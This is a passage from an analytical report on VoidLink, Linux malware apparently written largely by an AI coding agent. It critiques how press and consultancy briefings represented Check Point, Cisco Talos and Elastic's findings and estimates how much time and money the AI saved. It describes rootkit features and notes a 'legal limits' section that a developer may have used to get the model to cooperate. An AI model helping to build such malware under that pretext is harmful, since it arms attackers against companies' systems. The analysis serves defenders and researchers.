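On Friday 23 January, Ankura covered VoidLink again under the heading "Rising Threats of AI-Generated Malware and Stealthy Cyber Attacks". This time it described a "concerning trend" of individual hackers using AI to develop sophisticated malware quickly and "with minimal resources". At the end of the item, unnamed experts warned that one person or a small team could now make malware as capable as that of "large cybercriminal organizations".

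Check Point's second report, published in between, justified only part of this change. Ankura no longer mentioned that VoidLink had no known victims, although it had told clients so three days earlier and The Hacker News, one of its sources, repeated the point. VoidLink was also Ankura's only example of malware made with AI, and one example is not enough to show a trend.

Ankura also mixed up who had done the work. Check Point had written that AI authored VoidLink "almost entirely", probably under one person's direction. Ankura wrote that VoidLink was "almost entirely created by a single person with AI assistance". This was probably a slip, since Ankura's heading calls the malware AI-generated. But a client who took the sentence literally would have thought that a person did almost all the work, which is the opposite of the best-supported part of Check Point's conclusion.

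For VoidLink, Ankura listed three press articles, from BleepingComputer, The Hacker News and The Register, but neither of Check Point's reports. The BleepingComputer article, *VoidLink cloud malware shows clear signs of being AI-generated* (Toulas, 2026), and the Hacker News article both retell Check Point's findings, so Ankura's second item was at least two steps away from the evidence.

The phrase "minimal resources" may come from what Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point Research, told The Hacker News. Smadja said that building such a platform had "previously required coordinated teams and significant resources", which could easily be read to mean that it now requires very few. Smadja gave no figures, and Check Point's January reports do not include what VoidLink cost to make.

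The comparison with large criminal organisations is harder to justify. Check Point had written that experienced individuals can use AI to build frameworks that "resemble" those of sophisticated groups. The Hacker News, in its own words, compared such frameworks with what had been "available only to nation-state adversaries". Neither compared VoidLink with the malware of a large criminal organisation. Check Point's second report named only one criminal group, FunkSec, and used it as the example of inexperienced offenders using AI.

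Ankura's sentence is only about malware, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that one person can now do everything a criminal organisation does. Such an organisation also has to break into companies, negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds. VoidLink helps with none of those tasks, only with what the attacker does once on a server.

Thales' *Weekly Summary Cyberattacks january 15-21* (2026), a short digest from the French defence company's security business, described AI as speeding up malware development "when used by a capable individual rather than inexperienced actors". Ankura did not mention the developer's skill, so its clients could conclude that any hacker with a subscription to the right AI tool could have made VoidLink.

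Ankura's second briefing also reached readers beyond its clients through Mondaq, a website that republishes articles by professional firms, which carried it on 30 January. Ankura is a general consultancy with more than 3,000 clients in 55 countries, and many readers of its digest are probably managers without the time or training to look up the original research.

### PDFSider had no known link to AI

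Ankura's second item also covered the Windows malware PDFSider, which it introduced with the word "Similarly". SecuritySenses' *January 26, 2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Briefing* (2026) describes PDFSider as a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, that ransomware attackers had used. They install it by sideloading, or getting a legitimate program to load a malicious file. The briefing credits the security company Resecurity with discovering PDFSider and describes what the malware does without attributing any of it to AI.

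Ankura also did not claim that AI had helped anyone write PDFSider, and neither do the headlines of the two articles it listed as sources. Those headlines describe the malware as "APT grade" (of the standard expected from well-resourced attackers) and report its use on the network of a Fortune 100 company. Ankura seems to have meant that the two programs are similar because both are good at hiding.

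The pairing is still misleading. Ankura described VoidLink and PDFSider together, called them "these tools" and then warned about AI, so a reader could come away believing that AI-written malware had already hit a large company, which neither case showed. In January, there was strong evidence that AI had written VoidLink, but no victims were publicly known. PDFSider did have victims, but it had no known link to AI.

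### Four details in the press

Like Ankura, the press had to fit a qualified finding into a headline and a few paragraphs. Four details show how well different outlets did this.

Press reports differed in how firmly they said that VoidLink had a single developer. Check Point's January report called this "likely". Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* and Security Affairs' *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI* both kept that word. Toulas kept the doubt with "believed", and The Hacker News with "assessed". TechRadar's *Hackers have finally made sophisticated AI generated malware* stated without qualification that a single developer had created it, but then referred to the "lead developer", which suggests there were others.

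One article left out the qualification "likely" even in a direct quotation of the report. *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, published in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, gives the report's words as "a single individual was able to turn VoidLink" from a concept into a working system. The English report has "a single individual likely drove". Calcalist may have translated the report or used a Hebrew version from the company, so the newspaper did not necessarily make the change. Check Point itself had dropped "likely" by March.

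Accounts of how long VoidLink took to build varied more. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the researchers' observations suggested "just four weeks", then quoted Check Point's "less than a week" in the next paragraph without explaining the difference. Four weeks does not appear in either of Check Point's January reports. The magazine may have meant how long the researchers had watched VoidLink grow by Christmas, which would be about four weeks. Gülen (2026) used the headline *How AI built VoidLink malware in just seven days*, with "less than a week" just below it. Ansaldo (2026), in *How VoidLink Signals the Dawn of Machine-Built Malware*, wrote "roughly seven days".

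These small differences in the number of days matter less than the differences over what had been built by then. Toulas and The Hacker News stayed close to Check Point's phrase, "first functional implant". Security Affairs said VoidLink was "fully functional" in under a week, and Ankura said the developer created the whole framework in that time, but several parts were still unfinished in January.

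Check Point's second report mostly refers to "the developer" and occasionally to a "threat actor", the industry's term for anyone behind an attack or malicious tool, whatever their motive. Some journalists used more criminal-sounding terms. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) used "bad actor", and TechRadar wrote of "hackers" and a new era of cybercrime. Infosecurity Magazine reported that VoidLink had at first looked like the work of a "cybercriminal operation", although Check Point's first report had not concluded that criminals were behind it.

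Check Point partly encouraged this reading. Its post for general readers introduces the subject with "Cyber criminals have experimented with AI before". VoidLink may well be a criminal's tool, but in January nobody outside the project knew what it was for, and Cisco Talos later could not rule out that some of its use was authorised security testing.

Check Point gave no cost in January, and neither did The Hacker News, Infosecurity Magazine, TechRadar or Calcalist, but Ankura added one.

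| Detail | Check Point in January | Kept by | Added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | "Likely" | Toulas, The Hacker News, Infosecurity Magazine, Security Affairs | "Likely" dropped by TechRadar, Calcalist and Ankura |
| Time taken | First working implant in under a week | Toulas, The Hacker News | "Four weeks" added by Infosecurity Magazine; "fully functional" by Security Affairs; "first implant" dropped by Ankura |
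| Who the developer is | "Developer" or "threat actor", purpose unclear | The Hacker News | "Cybercriminals" added by Ankura; "hackers" by TechRadar |
| Cost | Not given | No figure in The Hacker News or Calcalist | "Minimal resources" added by Ankura |

Some errors changed the argument. TechRadar wrote that VoidLink "isn't a fully AI generated malware", and seems to have misread Check Point's remark that it was "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack". Check Point meant that a person, rather than an AI, would run any attack. The remark was not about how much of the code the AI wrote.

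Techzine's *As VoidLink proves, malware is becoming AI-driven* reported that, according to Check Point, the company's replication left "little doubt" that VoidLink came from an AI. Check Point had used a similar phrase, but about the match between the source code and the written coding rules. Techzine's version makes the replication sound like the decisive test, although it was the least well documented part of the investigation.

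Ansaldo, writing on 24 February, credited both Check Point and Ontinue with arguing that one operator could now match a whole development team. Ontinue had argued that an AI wrote the implant, but had not investigated how many people were involved. Readers would have thought two companies had independently concluded that the developer worked alone, when only Check Point had. Ansaldo also left out Cisco Talos's report of victims, which had appeared two weeks earlier.

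The amount of coverage is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Techzine drew partly on BleepingComputer, and SC Media's *AI shows hand in VoidLink malware development* is a short summary of BleepingComputer's article, which Ankura also used. All four depend on one company's reading of files it had found.

### Outside experts

Few of the articles quote anybody from outside the companies that analysed VoidLink, and the experts they do quote add little to the evidence.

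The best-known person quoted in the coverage is Craig Jones, a former director of cybercrime at INTERPOL, but he did not assess VoidLink. The Hacker News ended its article on VoidLink by covering a white paper on criminal services by Group-IB, another security company. Commenting on that paper, Jones said that AI has "industrialized cybercrime" and that criminals can now buy what once required skilled operators and time. His remark would not support Check Point's conclusion even if it had been about VoidLink, because buying a ready-made service is different from building a tool with a coding agent.

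Commenting on VoidLink, Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Ansaldo that defenders could use "AI-aware honeypots", decoy systems that would act as traps "for the AI itself". In an Infosecurity Magazine article, he described how "we" plant fake weaknesses and system information to make a language model hallucinate or follow false lines of reasoning. Acalvio evidently has a commercial interest in this approach.

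The proposal does not fit VoidLink well. AI wrote the program, but no analysis has found a language model making decisions inside the finished implant, so there is no known model in it that could hallucinate. Check Point's Pedro Drimel told Cybersecurity Today that the next thing to look for was attackers using AI to adapt their code or choose victims after a break-in. An ordinary decoy server might still catch VoidLink, as it might catch handwritten malware. Varadarajan's more elaborate traps would be useful against an AI agent that carried out the attack itself.

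Enterprise Security Tech was more sceptical about the developer than most of the press. It wrote that VoidLink "does not mean AI is creating elite attackers overnight" and pointed to rough edges that an experienced developer would normally have removed. This usefully corrects headlines about a new era, though the publication still expects many more custom-made implants. An expert in a hurry could also have left those rough edges.

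Jim Love, the host of Cybersecurity Today, had to revise part of the story on air. In his news item, he had said the concern was VoidLink's "originality and technical innovation" as well as its speed, but Rath told him in the interview that VoidLink contained no new technique. The interview gave listeners a better account than the news item because Love asked how the researchers knew what they claimed.

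### Official notices

At least two official bodies passed on the news, but neither offered its own assessment. *VoidLink cloud malware shows clear signs of being AI-generated*, a notice from the computer security incident response team at Nigeria's telecommunications regulator (NCC-CSIRT), consists of a sentence based closely on the opening of Toulas's article, an appeal to "stay vigilant", and a link. The notice keeps the qualifier "believed".

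ADGM, the international financial centre in Abu Dhabi, listed VoidLink in a security newsletter that also covered Microsoft's January 2026 updates. The entry's title contains the phrase "Targets Linux Cloud Servers" but does not mention AI. ADGM classed VoidLink as a "campaign", a word for a series of attacks, although Check Point had seen none. ADGM rated it "Medium", the same rating it gave a scheme that used fake PayPal notices to steal passwords.

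An official notice can make a claim look better established than it is, especially when someone else cites the notice without following the link. The Nigerian team's notice is evidence that the team thought the news worth spreading, not that government analysts examined VoidLink and agreed with Check Point.

### The commercial interest

Most of the people who described VoidLink as dangerous work for companies that sell protection against such threats, and customers who worry about AI-written malware are more likely to buy that protection. Check Point Research ended its first report by naming two of its own products, which it said "provide comprehensive coverage" and protect against the threats it had described. The post for general readers goes on from VoidLink to list what organisations need, including "prevention-first security strategies" and tools that can adapt "at machine speed".

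Scepticism about this kind of publicity is common in the industry. IBM, which sells security services itself, reports in a general guide to AI malware that many experts regard discussion of the subject as "pure speculation and more than a little marketing". The guide is not about VoidLink, which several companies have analysed, so "speculation" would be the wrong word for it. "Marketing" is a fairer charge against some of what Check Point wrote about the program.

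Love raised the problem in the podcast interview, telling the two researchers that the show's audience was "the most suspicious about vendors". Love then partly answered for them, saying that research teams were, as far as Love understood, largely independent. This is not a strong assurance, since Love also mentioned knowing people at Check Point very well. Rath said the main aim of the research was to find interesting malware and write about it, and described better products as a "byproduct".

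The researchers were more restrained than their company's publicity. In its general post, the company wrote that AI "changes the economics of malware development". Rath told Love that AI would make malware easier to develop, but called this "only partly true" because VoidLink's developer still had to understand malware, Linux and systems engineering. Rath also expected AI to speed up attackers and defenders about equally. The company's commercial interest seems to have affected the headlines and the advice more than the technical findings.

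A security company can also gain by reassuring people. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reported Unit 42's finding that very few AI-linked samples had reached its customers' machines. The finding was good publicity for Unit 42's parent company, whose products had caught them all.

The best reply to the objection is that other people could check some of the evidence. Check Point's first report lists the digital fingerprints of nine VoidLink files, so other analysts can find the same files in their own collections. Sysdig published its suspicion of AI use before Check Point announced that it had proof, and Ontinue later found further signs of AI use in the implant. Elastic Security Labs examined a separate set of source code. Check Point also thanked an outside researcher, @huairenWRLD, who investigated VoidLink after the first report and worked with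 the company.

These companies compete, and a firm can build its reputation by showing that a rival was wrong. Cisco Talos, for example, contradicted Check Point's public statement that VoidLink had no victims. But they all sell security, so none has much reason to argue that a new kind of malware is unimportant. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that VoidLink is real and that AI helped to write it, but weaker evidence of how much anyone should worry.

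Outsiders have also been unable to check the claim the press liked best, that one person did a team's work. That claim depends more on the developer's plans and TRAE files than on the malware itself. Check Point showed those files only in pictures, translated headings and short descriptions, which are not enough for another company to test the dates or repeat the replication.

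## Cisco Talos and Elastic: earlier versions and signs of real use

When Ankura and most of the press covered VoidLink in January, nobody had publicly linked it to a real attack. Cisco Talos did so on 10 February, and some of the victims it reported date from before the earliest plan that Check Point recovered. In March, Elastic Security Labs published an analysis of the rootkit's source code and also took the code as evidence of real use.

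### The attacker Talos calls UAT-9921

Talos attributed the attacks to UAT-9921, its label for an attacker or group it had not described before. It has "medium confidence" that UAT-9921 has been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily with VoidLink. Security companies use that phrase for a conclusion that is plausible but based on incomplete evidence. Talos does not describe its evidence.

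Talos is more confident that UAT-9921 got in either by using login details obtained beforehand or by exploiting flaws in server software, notably Apache Dubbo, a toolkit for connecting parts of a company's systems. Talos also saw signs of malicious documents but could not obtain any. Once inside, the attacker used VoidLink to hide, ran its control server on compromised machines, and scanned for more targets inside and outside the victim's network.

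Most of the victims were technology firms, and some were in financial services. Talos doubts that UAT-9921 chose them individually, because it scanned whole blocks of neighbouring internet addresses. Talos refers to "multiple" victims but does not say how many, where they were or what they lost.

UAT-9921 did not seem to use AI in the attacks. Talos accepts that AI helped build VoidLink, but the break-ins relied on passwords, software flaws and a free scanning tool, as break-ins have for years. So if AI let one person match a professional group, it did so only in making the software.

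Talos expects this to change. It imagines an implant that requests a missing tool from the control server, and an AI agent that writes the tool while the human operator keeps exploring. Talos thinks such a feature would not be hard to add, because VoidLink's server already builds some components on request, but it does not report finding one.

### A version 1.0 in September

Talos dates the earliest "VoidLink-related victims" to September 2025, about two months before the project supposedly began. It does not think this necessarily contradicts Check Point, because it believes that Check Point's documents describe the development of version 2.0 and that the September victims had version 1.0.

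If that is right, the developer already had a program good enough to use against real companies and spent the week building its successor, rather than taking VoidLink "from concept" to a working program in that time. Check Point believes the developer gave the AI a minimal codebase at the start. That codebase could have been version 1.0 or part of it, since an attacker can control a server with a fairly basic implant.

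An earlier version would also limit what we can say about AI's share of the work. TRAE SOLO was not publicly available in time to write a program that was in use in September. The developer may have had early access to it, used another AI tool or written version 1.0 by hand. Check Point's evidence that AI wrote nearly everything applies only to the version whose files it found.

However, there is little public evidence for version 1.0. Talos published rules for detecting VoidLink but no sample from September, and it does not explain how it recognised the version. The term "VoidLink-related" is also ambiguous, because an attacker could have broken into a company in September and installed VoidLink there in December. Talos probably means that VoidLink itself was present in September, since it gives a version number, but a dated sample would show whether it was.

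The version numbers are too inconsistent to show how many versions came before November. Check Point's written account does not mention a version 2.0, although Talos may have taken the number from the pictures of the documents. The first sample, labelled 3.0, appeared only about a week after the plan that Talos assigns to version 2.0. In the source code that Elastic examined, the rootkit is also labelled 3.0, but there the number is part of a disguise as a driver from the chip company AMD. Comments in the same collection call the newest variant "v5".

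Check Point neither accepted nor rebutted the earlier date. Pedro Drimel told The Hacker News (2026) by email that the company had seen no evidence of VoidLink's use in September or of the attacker's activity since 2019. He added that it could not "independently verify activity outside of the datasets and sources available to us". Check Point's investigation started with a file uploaded in December, so it could easily have missed attacks in September.

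Check Point Research's March digest, published almost seven weeks after Talos's report, repeats that the AI agent did the work in under a week. It does not mention the September victims or that another company had questioned the start date.

Some form of VoidLink probably existed before late November. Check Point's own discovery of a starting codebase suggests this, even if Talos is wrong about September. Nobody has shown how much that earlier program could do, so it is hard to calculate how much time the AI saved.

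### Elastic's collection of source code

During an investigation, Elastic found a large dump of files containing source code, compiled programs and installation scripts for VoidLink's rootkit. Elastic does not say where it found them. They may have come from the same exposed server as Check Point's files, in which case the two companies examined different parts of one leak.

Elastic attributed the files to VoidLink's developer because they had Chinese comments and used Alibaba's cloud, but that would also fit many other Chinese programmers. Sysdig's January analysis provides a much stronger link. Sysdig found a rootkit with the same internal name and one of the same Chinese comments, and the address of its control server also appears in Elastic's files.

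Elastic counted at least four generations of the rootkit in the collection, from a variant for CentOS 7, an older Linux system, to one called "Ultimate Stealth v5". This looks like the long history that Talos's account would require, but Elastic gives no dates for the files.

Elastic's order for the four generations mostly follows the age of the Linux systems each variant was meant for, which may not be the order in which the developer made them. Someone who wants to attack both old and new servers needs rootkits for both. Check Point Research had found that VoidLink has a family of rootkits and chooses one to suit the machine. The file that Elastic puts first also has "v2" in its name and lists five rounds of changes, so the developer may have been revising it while working on the newer ones. Some of the four generations could be versions for different target servers rather than successive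 products.

A folder of experiments shows the order of development more clearly. Linux administrators commonly use two tools to list a machine's network connections, and because the tools get their information in different ways, a rootkit that deceives one may fail against the other. Elastic counted ten successive attempts to hide connections from the newer tool. The early attempts were unreliable, but by the later ones the developer had arrived at the method used in the finished rootkit. The folder also holds six versions of a program for hiding running processes.

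The ten attempts do not show whether the work took an afternoon or several months. Writing that many versions by hand would be a lot of work, but a coding agent can write a new one in minutes.

### Signs of a conversation and of testing

Some of the ten attempts contain comments that number the possible approaches and suggest what to try next. Elastic thought these comments looked like a model's reasoning left in its output. It also thought the CentOS rootkit's list of changes resembled a conversation with a chatbot. The list has five rounds, which deal in turn with security faults, stealth, compatibility, stability and defences against investigators, and each round has its own numbered fixes. Elastic suggests what the user might have typed before each one, such as "Now improve stealth".

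Elastic reconstructed those requests from the list rather than finding them in the files. A methodical human programmer might organise a list of changes in the same way. The comments about approaches are better evidence, though programmers also leave notes about things they have tried. The AI explanation is convincing because Check Point had already found the TRAE files. Without them, Elastic's argument would face much the same objections as the stylistic evidence from Sysdig and Ontinue.

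Elastic was also sure that a person had taken part. The collection included rootkits compiled for particular kernel versions, and the repeated attempts looked like real debugging. According to a comment, the developer moved one function to another component because it was "more stable" there. Elastic concluded that the operator had probably set the requirements, tested the results on real systems and reported the errors to the model.

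The files show that the code ran and failed before it worked. They are weaker evidence that a human ran it, because a coding agent can also test and correct its own work. Kernel code makes human involvement more likely, since a person may have had to restart a crashed machine or provide a separate one for tests. But an agent with access to disposable virtual machines could have done the testing alone, and Elastic does not consider this possibility.

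The developer could have combined this trial and error with the orderly sprints in Check Point's account, though the two seem at odds. The folders Check Point recovered include bug reports and research on the technique that caused the trouble. A specification can require a rootkit to hide network connections, but the developer and the AI had to try methods to find out which was stable. If the developer then wrote the answer into the specification, Check Point's replication would have benefited from those failed attempts.

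### Who made it and who used it

Talos does not explain its remark that development "seems to be split into teams", which may come from the AI-written plan. Talos evidently knew of the planning, because it cites "code planning done using the AI enabled IDE" (a programming environment such as TRAE) as a sign that the attacker knows Chinese. Unless Talos has other evidence, the remark should not count against the view that a single person developed VoidLink.

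Talos has a better argument about the link between the developer and the attackers. UAT-9921's operators had source code for parts of the rootkit and tools for communicating with implants without using the control server. Talos inferred that the operators had inside knowledge of how the implants communicate. This would make sense if they had built VoidLink themselves or knew the person who did.

But they could also have got both without knowing the developer. Sysdig found that one version of the implant carried the rootkit's source code, and that the developer had embedded a script for sending commands straight to the rootkit. A customer who received such a build would have had the code and the script. The developer had also left source code on an open server, where others could have found it. Talos may have seen different code and tools, but it does not describe them in enough detail to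 tell.

Talos says it is unclear how separate the developers and operators are, which matters for the claim that one person built VoidLink. If the developer belonged to a group that had been breaking into companies since 2019, colleagues could have suggested features, supplied test machines and reported what failed in real attacks. AI might still have replaced programmers the group would otherwise have needed, but the developer would not have been working alone in the way the headlines implied. Years of experience would also fit Sysdig's description of a skilled developer better than the idea of a novice whom AI had made dangerous.

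If UAT-9921 bought or found VoidLink, Check Point could be right that one person made it. UAT-9921 could even be that person, because Talos uses the label for a pattern of activity, however many people are behind it. Talos does write that a "small team" would have struggled to build VoidLink in about two months without AI, but that is an opinion about the amount of work and isn't evidence that a team built it.

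Elastic adds no evidence about the number of developers. It repeats Check Point's conclusion that there was only one but refers to "developers" in its own analysis, and neither the comments nor the failed attempts show how many people were giving the AI instructions. The case that one person wrote VoidLink is therefore about as strong as it was in January, but the case that this person had no associates is weaker, because Talos found people using the program in attacks and nobody knows how they got it.

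### Elastic's "actual targets"

Elastic also took two internet addresses in its files as a sign of VoidLink's "operational use on actual targets". The addresses, both in Alibaba's cloud, appeared in the usage examples of a script for sending commands to the rootkit. But the table at the end of Elastic's analysis labels both "Operator IP", which would make them the attacker's own machines.

The table is almost certainly right about one of the addresses. Sysdig had decoded the control server's address from VoidLink's loader in January, and Ontinue found the same address in the implant in February. That address is one of Elastic's two. The developer had probably tested the rootkit on that server and then used its address as an example.

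The server probably didn't belong to a victim, although Talos found that UAT-9921 ran control servers on machines it had broken into. Check Point found the developer's plans and source code when it investigated VoidLink's server, and few people would keep an entire project on a hacked machine whose owner might notice. None of the three companies identifies the machine at the other address, which may have been a target or another test server.

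Elastic's other signs of use are no stronger. A script that starts the rootkit at boot looks for it in a folder with the same name as one in the developer's collection. Elastic thought this suggested active deployment, but a developer's test machine would have the same setup. Elastic made a similar inference from how the rootkit handles an awkward feature of CentOS 7, though it remarked that anyone who has written kernel modules for that system would recognise the problem. A developer could therefore have encountered it without attacking anybody.

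The files show that someone had tested the rootkit and prepared it for use, but they do not show a victim. Ontinue had similarly described VoidLink as ready for use, calling it "a deployable implant with real C2 infrastructure behind it". VPN Central, covering Elastic's analysis, found no public source that proved large-scale deployment. The evidence for real attacks therefore comes only from Talos.

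### Crime or an authorised test

Talos could not rule out that the attacks it saw were "red team exercises", in which an organisation pays specialists to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. It raised this possibility because VoidLink has an activity log and "Viewer" accounts, which would let a client check the testers' work. Testers may also use existing passwords and software flaws, as UAT-9921 did.

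Check Point Research had not ruled out a legitimate purpose either. The developer's early instructions to the AI included a section on legal limits and compliance. Check Point thought this was meant to make the project look respectable, and perhaps to get the model to cooperate. That is probably right, though someone making a tool for lawful tests could have written the same section sincerely.

UAT-9921's use of VoidLink is more informative than the user accounts. Testers normally agree with a client on which systems they may attack. UAT-9921 scanned whole blocks of addresses and used compromised machines to look for targets outside the victim's network, where the victim's permission would not apply. The activity also affected at least two industries between September and January. A testing firm might have clients in different industries, but the scans are harder to explain as testing. Talos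 could have asked the victims whether they had ordered a test, but it does not say whether it did.

Few later accounts repeated the caveat. The Hacker News did, but *New threat actor UAT-9921 deploys VoidLink against enterprise sectors* (Paganini, 2026) left it out while quoting the passage about versions 1.0 and 2.0. A Cisco Talos newsletter also omitted it and stated without qualification that UAT-9921 had been active since at least 2019. A Cisco blog post promoting the company's security software referred to "real campaigns" and described VoidLink as "Not a repurposed penetration testing tool". The post also said that AI built the framework in under a week, although Cisco's own researchers had reported earlier victims.

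The break-ins were probably unauthorised, which would make them crimes in most countries whatever the attacker wanted. Their purpose is still unknown. Talos reports no ransom demands, thefts of money or sales of stolen data, and it does not connect UAT-9921 to a government. Ankura's description of VoidLink as a tool of "cybercriminals" is better supported than it was in January, but someone gathering intelligence could have left the same traces.

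## How much time and money AI saved

VoidLink's developer had a working version in less than a week, which is the best-known fact about the case. Nobody has measured how long the same work would have taken without AI, so the time saved can only be estimated. Estimates from the public evidence range from almost no saving to a factor of several hundred, mostly because they differ in when they start and stop counting and in what alternative they compare the work with.

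### Lines of code per day

A test report among the developer's files recorded more than 88,000 lines of code on 4 December, seven days after the date of the earliest plan. That is about 12,600 lines a day, or fewer than nine a minute around the clock, which an AI agent can easily write. But the developer would have had to read 21 lines a minute, ten hours a day, to get through it all. Either the developer left most of the code unread, as Ontinue's analysis also suggests, or much of it existed before the week began.

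The calculation assumes that no code existed before 27 November, although Check Point found signs that the developer had given the AI some code to start from. It also treats every line as equally useful. The total may include comments, blank lines and tests, and AI models often write more code than a task needs. A human programmer might have written a comparable program in far fewer lines, so the agent's output of 12,600 lines a day is a poor guide to how much work it saved.

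### Thirty planned weeks against one

The developer's plan seems to provide the missing comparison. It covered 30 weeks, and the program worked after one, which gives a speedup factor of 30. The earliest version of the plan covered 20 weeks, which gives a factor of 20.

But an AI wrote the plan, and nobody had worked out from experience how long three real teams would need. The developer had little reason to check the schedule, because no human teams were going to follow it. Its length probably reflects typical software plans in the model's training data. If the schedule had been 60 weeks long, the factor would have doubled without any change in the work.

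The plan also ends with a finished framework, while the week ends on 4 December with a first working version. VoidLink was still incomplete on 13 January, when Check Point published its first report. Counting up to that day gives 47 days, so the speedup is at most a factor of 4.5.

The start date is just as uncertain, because Cisco Talos reported victims from September. September to 4 December is 9 to 13 weeks, a speedup of about 2 to 3 times over the planned 30 weeks. That may be too low, since Talos believes the September victims had version 1.0 and the plan may cover only version 2.0. In that case, the 9 to 13 weeks include work on version 1.0 that the 30 weeks leave out. But the speedup may also be too high, because a program in use in September must have been started earlier. We also don't know how many of those weeks the developer spent working on VoidLink.

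| Counting from | Counting to | Time taken | Factor if humans needed 30 weeks | Factor if humans needed 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | 4 December | 1 week | 30 | 20 |
| 27 November | 13 January | 6.7 weeks | 4.5 | 3 |
| September | 4 December | 9 to 13 weeks | 2.2 to 3.2 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| September | 13 January | 15 to 19 weeks | 1.6 to 2 | 1 to 1.3 |

### An outside yardstick

A formula from before the AI era avoids relying on the AI's schedule. The engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO) in 1981, using data from 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW. Its basic form estimates effort from the length of the program alone:

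effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

A person-month is one person's work for a month. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, doubling the program's length slightly more than doubles the effort. For VoidLink, 88^1.05 is about 110, and multiplying by 2.4 gives about 264 person-months, or 22 years of work for one person. Boehm's formula for the schedule, 2.5 × effort^0.38, gives almost 21 months, which implies a team of about 13 people.

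If half the lines are padding, the estimate falls to about 128 person-months. The type of project matters even more. Boehm's constants of 2.4 and 1.05 are for his easiest class of project, a small team writing a familiar kind of software. For software that has to work within tight technical limits, he used 3.6 and 1.20, which would put VoidLink at 776 person-months. A kernel rootkit arguably belongs in that class, but a web dashboard doesn't.

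These figures are hard to reconcile with the AI's plan, because the three teams would have needed about 38 people in total to do 264 person-months of work in 30 weeks. Few malware developers have that many staff, so the formula's estimate is probably too high for VoidLink.

One reason is that people wrote the code in Boehm's projects. They had to think about and type each line, so a program's length was a reasonable guide to the effort. An agent can add another thousand lines with almost no effort, and the formula counts them as more labour saved, so a model that writes longer code than a task needs looks more productive than one that writes concise code.

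The formula also accounts poorly for modern tools. A fuller version adjusts for the quality of a team's software tools, but the best rating lowers the estimate by only 17%. Programmers today, with or without AI, can use free libraries and search engines that Boehm's teams did not have. Boehm's projects were also finished, while VoidLink was still incomplete.

The biggest problem with estimating the savings is that, without AI, the developer would probably not have written 88,000 lines. They could have adapted free hacking tools, bought someone else's framework or made a smaller one. Compared with those options, AI may have saved only a modest amount of time.

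Talos thinks a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in about two months without AI. This opinion is based on experience, not a formula, and sets only a rough minimum because Talos does not estimate how much longer the team would have needed. If the team had four people, two months would be 8 person-months, about a thirtieth of the COCOMO figure. Talos's judgement is still easier to believe than the factor of 30 or the 22 years, because it comes from people who study such frameworks and depends less on the line count.

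### What TRAE SOLO cost

The AI was cheap. In *SOLO is All You Need*, TRAE's own announcement, Shen writes that the Pro plan included SOLO without a separate subscription. *Trae Unveils Solo Coder*, a November 2025 article on the agent, gives the price as $1 for the first month and $10 a month after that. AI Tools Atlas, a directory of AI products, also lists Pro at $10, with larger plans at $30 and $100.

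The $10 plan came with 600 fast requests a month, followed by unlimited slower ones. Shen explains that each prompt counted as one request. If the developer wrote all 88,000 lines with one month's fast requests, each prompt had to produce about 147 lines on average. An agent can do that, so the cheapest plan with SOLO could have been enough.

The developer, who worked in Chinese, may instead have used TRAE's separate Chinese edition. AI Insight Log reported in *Trae China SOLO Goes Free* that TRAE had promised to make SOLO free there before 25 December and then delayed the change. ByteDance's coding model, which worked with TRAE, cost 9.9 yuan (less than $2) for the first month, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance unit launches Doubao-Seed-Code* (2025). Nobody has published the developer's bill, but it could easily have been $10 or less.

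We can illustrate the wage bill with pay rates from two studies by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. It paid experienced developers $150 an hour in one study and $50 in the next. Boehm's person-month has 152 hours, so 264 person-months come to about 40,000 hours, or $2 million to $6 million at those rates. Removing the padding halves this cost. A team of four working for two months would cost only about $60,000 to $180,000.

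These sums are not estimates of what VoidLink would have cost, since the developer may live somewhere with lower wages and might never have hired anyone. The $10 subscription also doesn't buy everything that $2 million in wages would, so it would be misleading to say that AI made malware 200,000 times cheaper.

### What the subscription price omits

Most obviously, the subscription price leaves out the developer's own time. A 60-hour week at METR's rates would be worth $3,000 to $9,000, hundreds of times that price. If the project took 13 weeks of full-time work, the time would be worth $26,000 to $78,000. The subscription price also leaves out whatever the developer already knew about Linux and malware.

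Testing costs money too. A rootkit has to run on many kernel versions, and a tool that recognises five cloud providers has to be tested on each. The developer also needed a control server. Renting a few machines is cheap, but it could have cost more than the AI. Setting them up and restarting them after crashes also takes time.

None of this gets an attacker into a victim's network. Once inside, someone has to run the attack, choose what to take and avoid being caught. Unit 42 concluded in August 2026 that creating malware and deploying it against a defended network are "different problems", and that malware authors had not managed to use AI to solve the second.

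That conclusion may already be out of date. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites, at a cost of "just $50" according to its headline. That figure almost certainly leaves out the hacker's own time, as the price of TRAE does. But it suggests that AI can now lower the cost of carrying out an attack as well as of writing the malware.

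Ankura's phrase "minimal resources" is therefore true of the AI subscription, but not of the whole project.

### What studies of programmers found

Unlike the VoidLink evidence, controlled studies can compare the same kind of work with and without AI. In METR's first study, between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

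METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect. Even an 18% reduction in time means working only about 1.2 times as fast.

METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and 25% for the developer with the highest estimate, but it could not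 include the tasks that developers had held back.

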